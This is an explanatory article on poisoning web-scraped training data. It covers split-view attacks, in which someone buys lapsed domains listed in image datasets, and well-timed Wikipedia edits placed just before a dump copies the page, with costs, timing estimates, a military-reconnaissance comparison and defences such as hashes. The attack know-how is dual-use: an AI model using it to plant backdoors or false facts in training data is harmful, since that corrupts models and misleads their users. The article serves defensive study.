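# Poisoning Web-Scraped Datasets, and What It Shows About Shaping Military Reconnaissance Data

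## How web pages and reconnaissance images become training data

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which together form its training dataset. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. For an image classifier, each example pairs a picture with a label such as "truck", and the trained model gives that label to similar pictures. A language model needs no separate labels because it trains by predicting the next word of the text. In both cases, someone who can change some of the examples may be able to change what the model does.

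In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places items in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The defender is whoever collects the data and trains the model. Most public research on the subject concerns civilian models, whose developers gather text and pictures from websites they do not own. Armed forces also train models, using pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones, and much of what those pictures show belongs to an adversary who knows that someone is watching. How far the civilian findings apply to military models depends on how each kind of data gets from its source to a model.

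### A picture's path from a web page

Suppose a hobbyist's website shows a photograph of a fishing boat. The page's code contains an image tag, which gives the web address of the picture file and often a short description called alt-text, meant for readers who cannot see the picture. A non-profit called Common Crawl runs a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Common Crawl publishes the results for anyone to use.

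*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the volunteer group LAION turned those crawls into an image dataset. The group searched Common Crawl's files for every image tag that had alt-text and downloaded each picture from its address. They removed duplicates and dropped pairs whose alt-text had fewer than five characters or whose picture file was smaller than 5 kilobytes. The main filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture or text into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description receive similar lists. The group computed the cosine similarity of each pair (1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) and discarded everything below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The boat picture would probably pass with the caption "blue fishing boat in harbour" and fail with "IMG_2041". About 413 million pairs remained.

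These steps of extracting, filtering and removing duplicates from collected data before training are together called curation. Curation can remove most of what a crawler collects. For LAION-5B, the larger successor, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports 50 billion pairs before the CLIP filter, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports 5.85 billion in the finished dataset, so nearly nine in ten pairs were removed.

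### Index datasets and snapshot datasets

LAION published a list of picture addresses rather than the pictures themselves. Each line gives a picture's address, its caption and some technical details such as height and width. This is called an index dataset, and each user must download the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attribute the practice to storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. They write such a dataset as a set of pairs (*url*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is the caption or label. The maintainer saw the content of *url*ᵢ at time *t*ᵢ, and a user downloads it at some later time *t*ᵢ′. LAION-400M as first released included nothing for checking that the content was the same at both times. A site's owner might have replaced a picture of a boat with one of a dog, or let the domain name expire so that a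 stranger could buy it, and the caption on the list would still describe a boat.

Schuhmann and colleagues released a tool, img2dataset, that makes downloading easy. It fetched 100 million pictures in 20 hours on a single computer, and at that rate the whole list would take a little over three days. Many people had reason to use it, since OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs it trained CLIP on and the LAION lists became the most common open substitute.

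Wikipedia's rules forbid crawling the live site, so model developers use its "dumps", complete copies of the encyclopedia's source text that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes. The dumps are a snapshot dataset, meaning a published copy of web content made on a schedule. Wikimedia used to start a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month, but it dropped the mid-month run in January 2026. Its developers recorded the change under *Publish Dumps 2* (2026) in Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task tracker. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, a full copy took nearly a day and went through the articles in order of their identification numbers. A vandal's edit that is on the page when an article is copied stays in the dump, even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

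Each user of an index dataset chooses when to download the files, so every user's collection is slightly different. A snapshot's publisher chooses when to collect the files, and all users receive the same ones. Common Crawl's archives are snapshots, so LAION-400M is an index derived from a snapshot.

### Poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning from evasion by when the attacker acts. Evasion happens after training and leaves the model unchanged, as when a sticker makes it misread a stop sign, whereas poisoning alters the model during training. Some poisoning attacks degrade a model's overall performance, which its developers are likely to notice when they measure its accuracy. Others change only its answers on a few chosen inputs.

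A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets, proposed in 2017 by Gu and colleagues, who added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any picture with the patch. A routine accuracy test can easily miss the backdoor, because ordinary test pictures contain no patch. However, the attacker has to get the patched images into the training data and later include the patch in an input to the finished model.

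In BadNets the attacker also wrote the labels, but attackers often cannot do this. For instance, someone who submits a malicious file to a security company does not control whether the company's software labels it malicious. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the item and leaves the labeling to others. With pictures, the alteration is often a perturbation, a small, computed change to the pixels that affects models but is barely noticeable to people. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label attacks more realistic, though they typically need more poisoned items.

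### How would the data get in?

The earliest poisoning research, in 2006 and 2008, targeted programs that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. Such programs train partly on material that attackers send, so researchers did not need to explain how an attacker's data would reach the training set. A spammer, for example, contributes to a spam filter's training data by sending spam. Later researchers turned to image classifiers and still assumed that attackers could add training data, although it was no longer obvious how a stranger's picture would enter the dataset. In a laboratory, experimenters can avoid this problem by editing files on a local disk and training a model on them.

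Carlini and colleagues cite dozens of papers of this kind and write that the literature "first presumes an adversary can modify a training dataset" and then studies how much damage follows, whether the attack can stay hidden, and how well defences work. The premise was reasonable for that purpose, because researchers can test whether a hundred altered pictures are enough to plant a backdoor without knowing how the pictures got into the dataset. But the results apply only if an adversary can get them in, and the likelihood of that depends on crawlers, schedules and filters, which an experiment on a local disk does not test. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they suggested that one possible explanation was that this question had been neglected.

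The attacker they assume is correspondingly weak, with little money and no inside knowledge. This person can change what a small number of the listed addresses serve, but cannot change the captions or the list itself.

Even this setting skips a step, because an address on LAION's list has already passed LAION's filters. New content has not. Capture by Common Crawl does not by itself place a page in a training dataset, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out for language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put the whole chain into one expression. They consider an attacker who posts text on other people's web pages, and they define the inclusion probability, the chance that one planted item ends up in the final training data, as a product:

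*P*(include) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured | injectable) × *P*(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that the page accepts outside text. The second is the chance that the crawler and extraction software save text that is on the page, and the third is the chance that saved text gets through curation. Site owners govern the first, and crawl operators and model developers govern the other two, so the attacker has little or no direct control over any of them and can only make more attempts. An attacker who wants *n* items in the final data must attempt about *n*/*p* placements, where *p* is the inclusion probability. If *p* is 1%, getting a hundred items into the final data would take about ten thousand attempts.

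### A picture's path from a sensor

Reconnaissance collection, the gathering of images, signals and reports about an adversary, begins with a request. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a doctrine note, divides the work into five processes: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. Suppose someone requests pictures of an airfield. In tasking, staff check that nobody has already answered the request, rank it against others and look for a sensor that can observe the target, given its "observable characteristics in time, space and spectrum". There are rarely enough sensors for every request, so a low-ranking one may have to wait. Then a satellite or aircraft takes the picture. Processing converts the raw data into a format that can be analysed or stored. An analyst exploits the picture, perhaps by counting the aircraft on the apron, and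 the result goes to whoever asked for it.

The picture has so far served as intelligence, and it must be labelled before it can serve as training data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, runs much of Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses computer vision to find objects in drone video and satellite pictures. Early on, people had to annotate drone video frame by frame. SpaceNews reported in May 2024 that Maven had relied on contractors for such labelling for years, while a newer programme, ASPEN, aimed to have government analysts label images as part of their normal work and to use those labels to improve the agency's models. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the same aim of converting analysts' structured observations into labels, and of managing labels, models and detections on a common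 platform. One NGA labelling contract has a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. In general terms, the airfield picture passes from sensor to archive, an analyst or contractor draws a box around each aircraft and names its type, and the labelled picture joins a training set. Public documents on particular military datasets give some of the detail, though governments keep most of it secret.

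A poisoned web dataset could also reach a military model without any sensor being involved. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that military developers increasingly start from open datasets and ready-made models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. The researchers think it unrealistic that an attacker could alter the pixels in pictures a military takes itself, since strict security protects both the data and the cameras. A printed patch on a tank or a building would not require access to either, because the camera itself would record it.

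### Where the two paths correspond

Shaping collection means arranging objects, activity or emissions so that enemy sensors record what one wants them to. The practice is much older than machine learning and is usually meant to deceive a person. The British doctrine note lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the limits on reconnaissance, and describes their aim as deceiving sensors and leading analysts to false conclusions. Data poisoning would also target a model later trained on the recorded pictures.

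In both cases, the attacker controls part of what the defender observes but no part of the defender's pipeline. A website's owner decides what file a crawler receives but does not run the crawler, the filters or the training. An airfield's commander decides what stands on the apron but does not control the satellite, the archive or the labelling. The analogy does not cover an attacker who breaks into the archive or bribes a labeller. Even where the analogy holds, the two cases can differ on four points.

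| Point of comparison | Web collection | Reconnaissance collection |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the source? | Whoever controls the page or address, down to the exact file it serves | The observed force controls the scene; the collector's sensor produces the file |
| Who knows when collection happens? | Index dataset: each user picks a download time. Wikipedia dumps: the schedule is public | The collecting force sets the tasking; the observed force has to infer it |
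| Who writes the label? | For LAION-400M, the page's author, through the alt-text; the list then fixes it | An analyst or contractor working for the collecting side |
| Can the defender check an item against an earlier copy? | Yes, if someone kept a copy or a hash of the original file | A stored file, yes; the scene at the moment of capture has no earlier copy |

The hash in the last row is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainers of LAION-400M and five other index datasets now publish hashes of the pictures, so a downloader can reject any file that differs from the original, though this also rejects files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, an index dataset of 3.3 million pictures, with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still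 online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

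## Expired domains in image datasets: a measurement without an attack

Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions pictures still online in 2023, 1.8 million had changed since 2018. Most of these probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website shrinking its pictures or saving them in another format. But whoever controls a picture's address can also replace the picture on purpose. In split-view poisoning, an attacker does this after the maintainers have compiled the dataset, so that later users download something the maintainers never saw. Carlini and colleagues described the attack in 2023 and revised their paper in 2024. Without serving anyone a false picture, they measured how much of the best-known image lists an attacker could take over, what that would cost, and how many people would have downloaded the attacker's files.

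### How a lapsed domain changes a dataset

A website's owner rents its domain name from a company called a registrar, usually for a year at a time. If the owner stops paying, the name eventually drops out of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and anyone can register it.

Suppose the hobbyist with the fishing boat gives up the website in 2022. For a while the picture's address does not work, and download tools skip it. Then a stranger registers the domain and puts a different picture at the same address. The next person to download LAION-400M gets that picture with the boat's caption, and the tool reports no error because the address returned a picture. LAION's CLIP filter does not help, because LAION ran it on the original picture in 2021. A user who runs a similar filter after downloading might catch a replacement that plainly does not fit its caption.

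Someone who buys an expired domain cannot affect anyone who downloaded the listed images before the sale. A research group that saved its copy in 2021 still has the original image of the boat. The attack therefore works only if listed domains are for sale and people still download the listed images years after the list is published.

### How much was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the DNS from data centres in two places, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist. This guards against mistaking a brief outage for an expiry. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale. They left out names already held by squatters, who buy up names to resell them, because buying from squatters is often slow and expensive. A patient attacker with more money could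 therefore have bought more domains than they counted.

To find out what a fixed budget could buy, the researchers ranked the domains by pictures per dollar and started with the best value. The table shows seven of the 13 datasets in the revised paper. The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the list, so it is approximate.

| Dataset and year | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of pictures |
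|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
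| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |

The paper's body text still gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which comes from the first version and its $10,000 budget. In the revised table, $1,000 buys between 0.01% and 0.61% of a dataset.

Older lists have generally lost more of their domains. The three oldest in the table contain pictures of celebrities' faces, labeled with the person's name, and between 3.7% and 6.5% of those pictures were on expired domains. But these lists are also small. With $1,000, an attacker could get about 190 pictures in PubFig, at roughly $5 each, or about 750,000 in COYO-700M. Training experiments would be needed to find out whether a model is more sensitive to the share of poisoned pictures or to their number.

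Most pictures on expired domains were not cheap to take over. In LAION-400M, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the listed pictures, or about 2.9 million, and $1,000 would buy domains hosting about 204,000 of them. In the first version of the paper, $10,000 would buy control of 0.06% of the list, barely more than the 0.05% that $1,000 buys in the revised version. The two versions used prices from different years, but the gap is small enough to suggest that an attacker would soon run out of cheap domains.

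Even a newly released dataset can include images on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.10% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, long enough for some of the first domains they visited to expire before publication.

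### What a picture costs

For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,800 pictures. At July 2023 prices, domains hosting that many cost less than $60 a year, or roughly 0.15 cents a picture. Carlini and colleagues used 0.01% as a yardstick because Carlini and Andreas Terzis had earlier poisoned a model by altering about that share of its training data, although in that experiment the attacker could also write the captions.

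The price is so low because some abandoned websites hosted many pictures. LAION-400M draws on 5.6 million domains, an average of about 73 pictures each. If an ordinary domain name costs around $12 a year, $60 buys five, and each would have to host some 8,000 pictures to reach the total. A buyer looking for value would choose only these few exceptional sites.

Someone who buys this way also has to accept whatever captions the sites have. That may be enough to put junk into a dataset, but an attacker who wants a model to mistake one particular photograph for an apple needs captions that mention apples. For their model-training test, Carlini and colleagues chose ten target words and found 1,000 pictures for each with the word in the caption, all on buyable domains. They limited the total price of those domains to $1,000 for all ten words, so the pictures cost at most about ten cents each on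 average, and no single word's set could have cost more than a dollar per picture.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual cost may have been lower, since the researchers did not buy the domains and replaced the pictures only in their own copy of the dataset. Still, ten cents is nearly 70 times the bulk price, and a dollar is nearly 700 times. The $60 figure is therefore the wrong price for an attack with a specific aim, though even $1,000 is within reach of many individuals. Both sums depend on a market in lapsed domain names, so neither can be applied directly to an army's cost of placing a decoy where a satellite will see it.

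### Who was still downloading?

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if someone still requests the pictures it used to host. To test whether anyone did, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of the ten datasets in the original study: the three available domains with the most pictures and three more chosen at random. From August 2022, their server recorded the time of every request, the full address requested and a scrambled version of the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

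The server returned "404 Not Found", the usual error for a missing page, for every picture request. Download tools skip such addresses, so users got the same dataset as if nobody had bought the domains. Each home page carried a notice that the domain was part of a research study and an offer to return it to its former owner, but no one got in touch.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six a second. Many had nothing to do with datasets, because search engines and other crawlers also visit old websites. Carlini and colleagues therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions within the same period:

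- It requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- At least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in the dataset.

A general crawler would usually fail at least one of the two conditions, because it also requested many other pages or missed most of the listed pictures. For Conceptual Captions, about 51,000 requests a month came from 2,401 IP addresses. The 90% rule alone reduced these to 70 addresses, and 64 met both conditions.

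The order of the requests supports this method. Carlini and colleagues plotted the requests for Conceptual 12M, a larger successor to Conceptual Captions, and found that most people downloading it went through the addresses from first to last. Because the index is in random order, anyone not working through the list would be unlikely to request the addresses in that sequence. Some downloaders finished in a few hours and others took weeks. Of all traffic to the domains, 77% carried the same outdated Firefox identification, which was hard-coded in the img2dataset tool.

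Over six months, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Conceptual 12M was the most popular dataset, with at least 33 downloads a month, while LAION-400M had at least 10. The true number is probably higher, because the 90% rule excludes users who spread a download over several IP addresses or wanted only part of a list. Partial downloads were common for the largest datasets, which people mostly used as a source for smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en.

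Carlini and colleagues could not tell from their log who the visitors were, whether they trained a model, or what filters they applied afterwards. Some may have been students trying out the download tool. The researchers showed that a stranger could control listed addresses and that users would fetch whatever was there. They could not measure the last factor in the inclusion probability, the chance that a replaced picture gets through curation, because their server returned only errors.

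### The search for a real attack

The method is cheap and had been available for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release and whose ownership had also changed, according to public registration records.

For Conceptual Captions, the researchers had the original files to compare with. Among domains hosting more than ten pictures, one fitted the pattern. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every picture request. Anyone downloading the list would have saved advertisements under captions written for other pictures, which is split-view poisoning in effect, though presumably not in intent. A stricter comparison using hashes found two more domains. Both registrations had lapsed for a time, but the owners were the same as before, and the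 websites had saved their pictures in a new format.

LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers instead compared the lists of numbers that CLIP had produced from the pictures in 2021 with those from their own downloads in April and August 2022. They treated a picture as modified if the cosine similarity between its old and new lists was below 0.99. By this measure, 183 million pictures, nearly half the dataset, had changed by August, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most modified pictures, and found none that looked malicious.

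This is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack on either list by the time of the study. The researchers could easily have missed a small or careful one. The LAION-400M sample covered roughly one in a thousand of the domains with changes, and the Conceptual Captions search skipped domains with ten pictures or fewer, which an attacker choosing by caption might buy. In LAION-400M, a perturbation that left the CLIP similarity above 0.99 would not have counted as a change. An attacker could also have restored the original pictures before the researchers looked, or served the false ones only to certain visitors. The researchers did not run this check on the other datasets. The search also took place before the paper made the method widely known, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tried the method since.

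### Hashes and their price

Checking each downloaded file against a published hash of the original prevents split-view poisoning. With a standard function such as SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The check also discards pictures that changed harmlessly. A user who had applied it to Conceptual Captions in 2023 would have kept only a third of the original list. A perceptual hash, which changes little when a picture changes little, would keep more, and COYO-700M came with hashes of this kind. But researchers have shown that an attacker can craft a picture to match a chosen perceptual hash, so these hashes offer little protection against deliberate tampering.

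A hash also detects only changes made after it was computed. LAION (2024) writes that it hashed the LAION-5B images in early 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, though the dataset had come out in 2022. If it hashed a fresh download, any image that someone had already swapped would have received a valid hash. The same applies to LAION-400M, whose hashes were presumably computed from a later copy, since the original files were gone. In 2024 LAION also compared the hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, which let it remove 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images without opening them.

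Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of every dataset in their original study. Six of those datasets now publish hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset. Three lists released after the paper's first version, including the image list of Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes. CommonPool, an April 2023 list of 12.8 billion images, does include them, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which audited the list for personal information.

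Publishing hashes does nothing unless users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes long before the study, but neither came with an official download program. For each dataset, Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs and found only one that could verify the files. Similarly, according to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every picture by default but does not compare it with anything unless the user turns on a separate setting. The page recommends this setting to people who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good. It is unknown how many people turn it on, but I would not expect a busy researcher to give up a large part of a dataset to stop an attack that nobody has seen.

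The paper's reviewers accepted it for a leading security conference but raised a related objection, that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no basic flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues agreed but replied that this describes every large dataset of the past decade. They compared the problem to well-known programming errors that still cause damage because people do not always use the perfect defences that exist. They also reported that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The reviewers are right about the novelty, but someone deciding whether to trust a downloaded dataset needs to know whether anyone ran the check.

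Another solution is to stop relying on other people's websites. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own copies of all the pictures in its dataset, so a lapsed domain does not affect them. This is possible because the pictures are understood to be in the public domain. The legal and storage problems that led to index datasets remain for billions of pictures under copyright.

### Figures since 2023

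Nobody seems to have published a newer count of expired domains in these lists. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, warns of split-view poisoning and repeats the figures of $60 and $1,000 from the same study. It recommends that maintainers publish hashes, that users check them when downloading, and that maintainers periodically download their own lists again to look for changes.

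More recent work shows how many addresses still return a file. *LEMoN* (2024), a paper on finding wrong labels, reports that 78% of the pictures in a subset of CommonPool (9.96 million of 12.8 million) were still available in November 2024. Some of the wrong labels it found arose because a picture had changed after its address went on the list. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76% of addresses returned a file in a larger crawl, which had tried 372 million addresses by early April 2026. Only about 40% of the addresses yielded a picture that also passed the crawl's size and quality checks.

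Neither figure measures how many domains have expired. An address can fail because the owner deleted just one picture or blocked the crawler, and a lapsed domain counts as a success if a new owner has filled it with other pictures. More of the old lists' domains have probably expired since 2022, but other buyers may have taken the best ones.

People still use the lists. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets, half a million of them in October 2024. This figure is not comparable with the 800 downloads from the earlier study because it counts copies of the lists, and many people who downloaded a list may never have downloaded the images.

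Expired domains cause the same trouble outside machine learning. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines systems that go on trusting a domain after it has changed hands. One is Maven Central, a public library of Java software unrelated to the Pentagon's Maven. Whoever controls a domain can publish there under the matching name. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* reports that 4,842 of 31,853 such names, or 15.2%, were tied to domains that had expired or changed owner. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* also describes a comparable attack that did take place. Someone bought a company whose add-on for the website software WordPress had more than 20,000 active installations, then published new versions containing malicious code. As with an expired domain, the buyer acquired something that other people's computers already trusted, although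 this purchase was of a working business and the targets were websites rather than models.

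## Wikipedia snapshots: a measurement of timing

Someone who buys an expired domain controls the images served from it for as long as the registration lasts, but a false edit to Wikipedia often lasts only minutes before another editor reverts it. An edit made at a random time will therefore probably be gone before the next snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot copies it. In the same paper that covers expired domains, Carlini and colleagues estimated how accurately an outsider could predict when a page would be copied, and how often a false edit would last until then.

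Developers train many language models on Wikipedia's text. The English edition supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and about 1.5% of the Pile, a much larger text collection. BERT's developers advised anyone reproducing their training data to download the latest dump, a snapshot of Wikipedia's content.

### Estimating the copy time

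In 2022, several programs built each dump of the English Wikipedia in parallel, each copying one section of the article list in order, so two articles could enter the same dump many hours apart. Wikimedia published live statistics on every dump, including its start time, and the programs moved through their sections at nearly the same speed from one dump to the next.

Suppose one dump started at midnight and reached an article about a small harbour town at 9 a.m. If the next dump starts at 2 a.m., it should reach the article at about 11 a.m. In general, the expected copy time is the new start time plus the article's delay in the previous dump:

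*C*₂ ≈ *S*₂ + (*C*₁ − *S*₁)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the start times of the previous and new dumps, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the times when they copy the article. An attacker who knows *C*₂ can plan around it, as an army can plan around a satellite's next pass.

Wikimedia did not publish *C*₁ for individual articles, so the researchers inferred it from the public edit history. If the June dump contains an edit of 30 May but lacks one of 3 June, the program copied the article between those two edits. A gap of several days is too wide to be useful, but the program copied neighbouring articles shortly before and after, and their edits narrow the gap. The researchers fitted a straight line through these narrower intervals, which placed the copy time to within 27 minutes on average, even assuming it fell at the least favourable point in the interval.

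Using the estimate to predict copy times in the next dump added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. The dumps were gradually getting faster, so the programs tended to reach an article a little before the predicted time. Carlini and colleagues added the two errors and assumed that an attacker could predict an article's copy time to within an hour.

### Too late or too early

An edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the article, and it may fail if it is made so early that someone reverts it first. To measure the risk of reversion, the researchers took all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by searching the editors' comments for words such as "rv". They assumed each reversion undid the edit immediately before it and measured the time between the two.

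| Time since the edit | Share still on the page |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of these edits disappeared within five minutes, but the rest lasted much longer. Editing an hour before the page is copied, instead of half an hour, lowers the chance that the edit survives until then by only about three percentage points, whereas an edit made a minute late misses the snapshot. An attacker who is unsure of the copy time should therefore err on the early side.

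To find the best compromise, Carlini and colleagues shifted every edit by the same amount *a* from its predicted copy time and calculated the share of edits that would get into the dump:

*A*(*a*) = average over all articles of *s*ᵢ(*a*) × *b*ᵢ(*a*)

For article *i*, *s*ᵢ is the chance that nobody reverts the edit before the program copies the page, and *b*ᵢ is 1 if the edit comes before the copying and 0 if it comes after. The researchers knew only the interval in which each page was copied. They used the late end for *s*ᵢ and the early end for *b*ᵢ, so that uncertainty about the time could only lower the estimate. The best value of *a* gave 0.065, meaning that an attacker who made one edit to every English article would have poisoned at least 6.5% of them.

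The 6.5% figure looks low beside the paper's reversion times. If a tenth of edits last more than a day, an attacker who knew only the dump's date could edit every article a full day early and still get about 10% of the edits into the dump, so I would treat 6.5% as a floor. The reversion times could be too long or too short. They include honest edits that another editor disagreed with, which probably last longer than obvious vandalism, but they leave out false edits that nobody has noticed.

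### What the estimate leaves out

Carlini and colleagues worked entirely from Wikipedia's published dumps and edit histories, so they did not test how Wikipedia would respond to an actual attack. Planting false edits and timing their removal would have been more accurate, but the researchers considered it unethical.

Wikipedia's response would matter most for a large attack. The English Wikipedia had more than six million articles in 2022, so poisoning 6.5% of them would have required more than six million edits in about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts and the IP addresses they use. The researchers left these measures out of the calculation and acknowledge that the measures would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. They also chose the best value of *a* with hindsight, though they think an attacker could have estimated it from older dumps.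 However, their calculation could understate the risk because it allowed only one attempt per article, while a persistent attacker could restore the false text after each reversion.

Smaller attacks are more plausible. Poisoning 0.01% of the English articles, the same share the researchers used as a yardstick for pictures, would mean changing roughly 650 of them. At a success rate of 6.5%, that would take about 10,000 well-timed edits, which is still enough to attract attention. Those articles would also be far less than 0.01% of a collection like the Pile, because Wikipedia is only a small part of its text.

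Someone who wants to damage one person's reputation may need to change only one article. In the first version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues cite DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia's dumps. A user might query it for politicians who were gang members, and a single false line in one article could add an innocent politician to the results. The error could persist for months, because such databases may update even less often than the dumps they draw on.

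### Other languages

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages from Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. The share of articles an attacker could have poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The share was higher than in English for 22 of the 35 languages.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the higher rates to more predictable dumps. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so the predicted times have less time to diverge from the actual ones. It also changes less between dumps, so the copying speed varies less. Some larger editions, including the Spanish and Italian, had rates close to the English figure.

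The editions with the lowest rates were not necessarily safe. In some small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, people edit so rarely that the researchers could place each copy time only within a wide interval. They counted this uncertainty against the attacker, which made the estimates very low. None of the researchers was an active Wikipedia contributor in any language, and they expected their lists of words for "revert" to be incomplete.

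Like the English estimate, the estimates for other languages don't account for rate limits and bans. But a poisoned article may do more harm in a smaller language, because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on text from 104 Wikipedias.

### Random order and a one-day hold

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, both of which require a false edit to survive longer to enter the published dump. One is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who cannot tell when the program will reach an article has to keep the false text on the page for up to the entire run. If the run lasts *D* hours and editors take Δ hours on average to remove vandalism, the researchers estimate that the defence protects a fraction 1 − Δ/*D* of the articles. They put Δ at 2.5 hours, far above the typical five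 minutes, because a minority of edits last for hours or days. With a run of 24 hours, this protects about 89.5% of articles. The English dump already took nearly that long, so Wikimedia would mainly have to change the order.

The remaining 10.5% is more than the estimated 6.5% an attacker could poison with no defence in place. Only the 6.5% is a cautious estimate that resolves every doubt against the attack, so the difference does not show that random order would help the attacker. A better comparison is with the 32% of edits that last at least an hour, since a careful attacker might edit about that far ahead. On that basis, random order would cut the attacker's success by roughly two thirds. The researchers point out that it would work less well against someone who used many accounts to keep restoring the false text.

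The other defence is a holding period, in which Wikimedia would copy an article, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime. It would have to ignore changes by other people, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete honest text. According to the researchers, extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors revert from 50% to 90%, a fivefold reduction in what is left in the dump. The reduction would be closer to threefold against an attacker who already had to edit an hour early.

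With a holding period, good timing no longer helps an attacker much, because even an edit made seconds before the copying would have to survive a day of review. The extra day matters little for a dump that comes out once a month.

Neither defence works if nobody notices the false edit in time. The 2.5-hour and 90% figures cover the English Wikipedia as a whole, but an attacker can choose a little-read article or a language with few moderators, where errors last longer. Editors quickly spot a page of insults but may never question a date that is wrong by one year. Carlini and colleagues also warn of gradual changes that look valid to human reviewers and affect only the models trained on them. An edit that stays on the page for months enters every dump made in that time, so the attacker does not need to predict when the page will be copied.

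### What Wikimedia has changed

The researchers reported the attack to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of the dump process, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month run and began publishing a new set of files, known internally as Dumps 2, alongside the old ones. The decision recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator recommends the new files as more stable. An earlier planning record, Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), lists the aims as guaranteeing service levels and switching off the old export. Neither record mentions poisoning, a random order or a holding period.

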